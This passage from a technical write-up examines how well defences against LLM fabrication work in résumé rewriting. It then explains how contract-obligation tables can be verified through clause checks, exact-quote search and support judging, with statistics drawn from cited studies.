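| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 9 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 9 | 6 |

The defences reduce the error count by about 95% at T=0, but the design guarantees most of that reduction. The same program removes and counts cloud-service errors, so their count with all defences has to be zero. Indukuri and Agrawal point out that this doesn't show the errors are really gone. The defences reduced the other errors from 7 to 3 at T=0 and from 9 to 6 at T=1.

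The temperature results are also uncertain. Without defences, errors fell as the temperature rose, but the counts varied so much between résumés that the standard deviation was larger than the average. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between T=0 and T=1 is about 1.1 errors per résumé, more than the difference itself (0.68). With all defences, errors rose from 0.12 to 0.24 per résumé, or from three to six in total. Temporal fabrications rose from one to four, which Indukuri and Agrawal consider the clearest sign that a model follows its prompt less closely at high temperatures. This is plausible, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time.

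The detector for content fabrication also misses a lot because it checks only company names and job titles. An invented claim such as a 90% speed improvement would pass. The detector probably raised false alarms too, for instance when "Senior Data Analyst" became "Lead Data Analyst".

Perhaps the most useful result is that the prompt rules (layer 4), used alone at T=0, produced no detected errors. The cloud-service count is meaningful here because the program that restores the original text was off. Indukuri and Agrawal argue that prompt rules are not enough at higher temperatures or with weaker models, but they tested these rules alone only with GPT-4.1 nano at T=0. They also do not report how much the rewriting improved the résumés, and a model that returned every résumé unchanged would also have no detected errors.

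### Checking the contract table

Contract rows are easier to check than résumés because each row includes a clause reference and an exact quote as evidence. A program can check that the clause exists and contains the quote, while an entailment check, an LLM judge or a person determines whether the quote supports the obligation.

The table applies these checks to seven faulty rows and one missing row.

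| Row | Clause exists | Quote is in that clause | Quote supports the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, clause 9, invented quote | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Four-hour response, clause 3, "promptly" added to the quote | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Monthly inspection, clause 4, quote from clause 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Monthly inspection, clause 4, quote from clause 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Payment within 14 days, clause 5, exact quote | Pass | Pass | Fail |
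| Insurance, clause 3, exact quote | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Payment with no deadline, clause 5, quote cut off after "invoice" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No row for the duty to send reports | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |

The quote from clause 2 with the wrong clause number fails only because the program searches the named clause, and it would pass a search of the whole contract. The cut-off quote passes every check because "The Client shall pay each valid invoice" is exact and supports a duty to pay, but the row omits the thirty-day deadline. If the program required the whole clause as the quote, the row would include the deadline.

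A quote can fail the search even if the model did not invent it. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a search for 5.4 million quotes about plants and animals, of which 90.1% were verbatim. Some of the others failed because of formatting, or because the evidence was in a part of the record that the program did not search. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotes from parents were verbatim, or 59.4% if punctuation is ignored. The prompt asked for the parents' own words but did not specify exact copying, so a clearer instruction might have prevented many of these failures.

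A text search also misses many errors. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used an LLM judge to assess clinical claims that already had at least one verbatim quote. By a strict standard, the quotes supported 36% of the claims from GPT-4.1 mini, 62% from GPT-5.4 mini and 79% from GPT-5 mini. By a lenient standard, the figures were 87% to almost 100%, so the results depend heavily on how complete the support must be. For GPT-5.4 mini, the quotes met the strict standard for 77% of claims under 25 words but only 52% of those with 35 words or more, which is a good reason to put only one duty in each row.

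The support check also makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 rows pass the two program checks but pair a quote with the wrong obligation. A judge that catches 80% of wrong rows and wrongly flags 5% of right ones would miss two of the ten wrong rows and send four or five right ones for review. About 2.3% of the accepted rows would still be wrong.

A program can help find omissions by listing every contract clause that no row of the table cites, and a person can then decide whether any of those clauses creates an obligation. This check should come last, because a wrong citation can hide an omission. Suppose the table has no row for the reports required by clause 4, and the inspection row cites clause 4 instead of clause 2. The program would list clause 2 but not clause 4 until someone corrects the inspection row. Even with correct citations, if a clause contains two duties and the table includes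 only one, the program won't list the clause, and only someone who reads it will find the missing duty.
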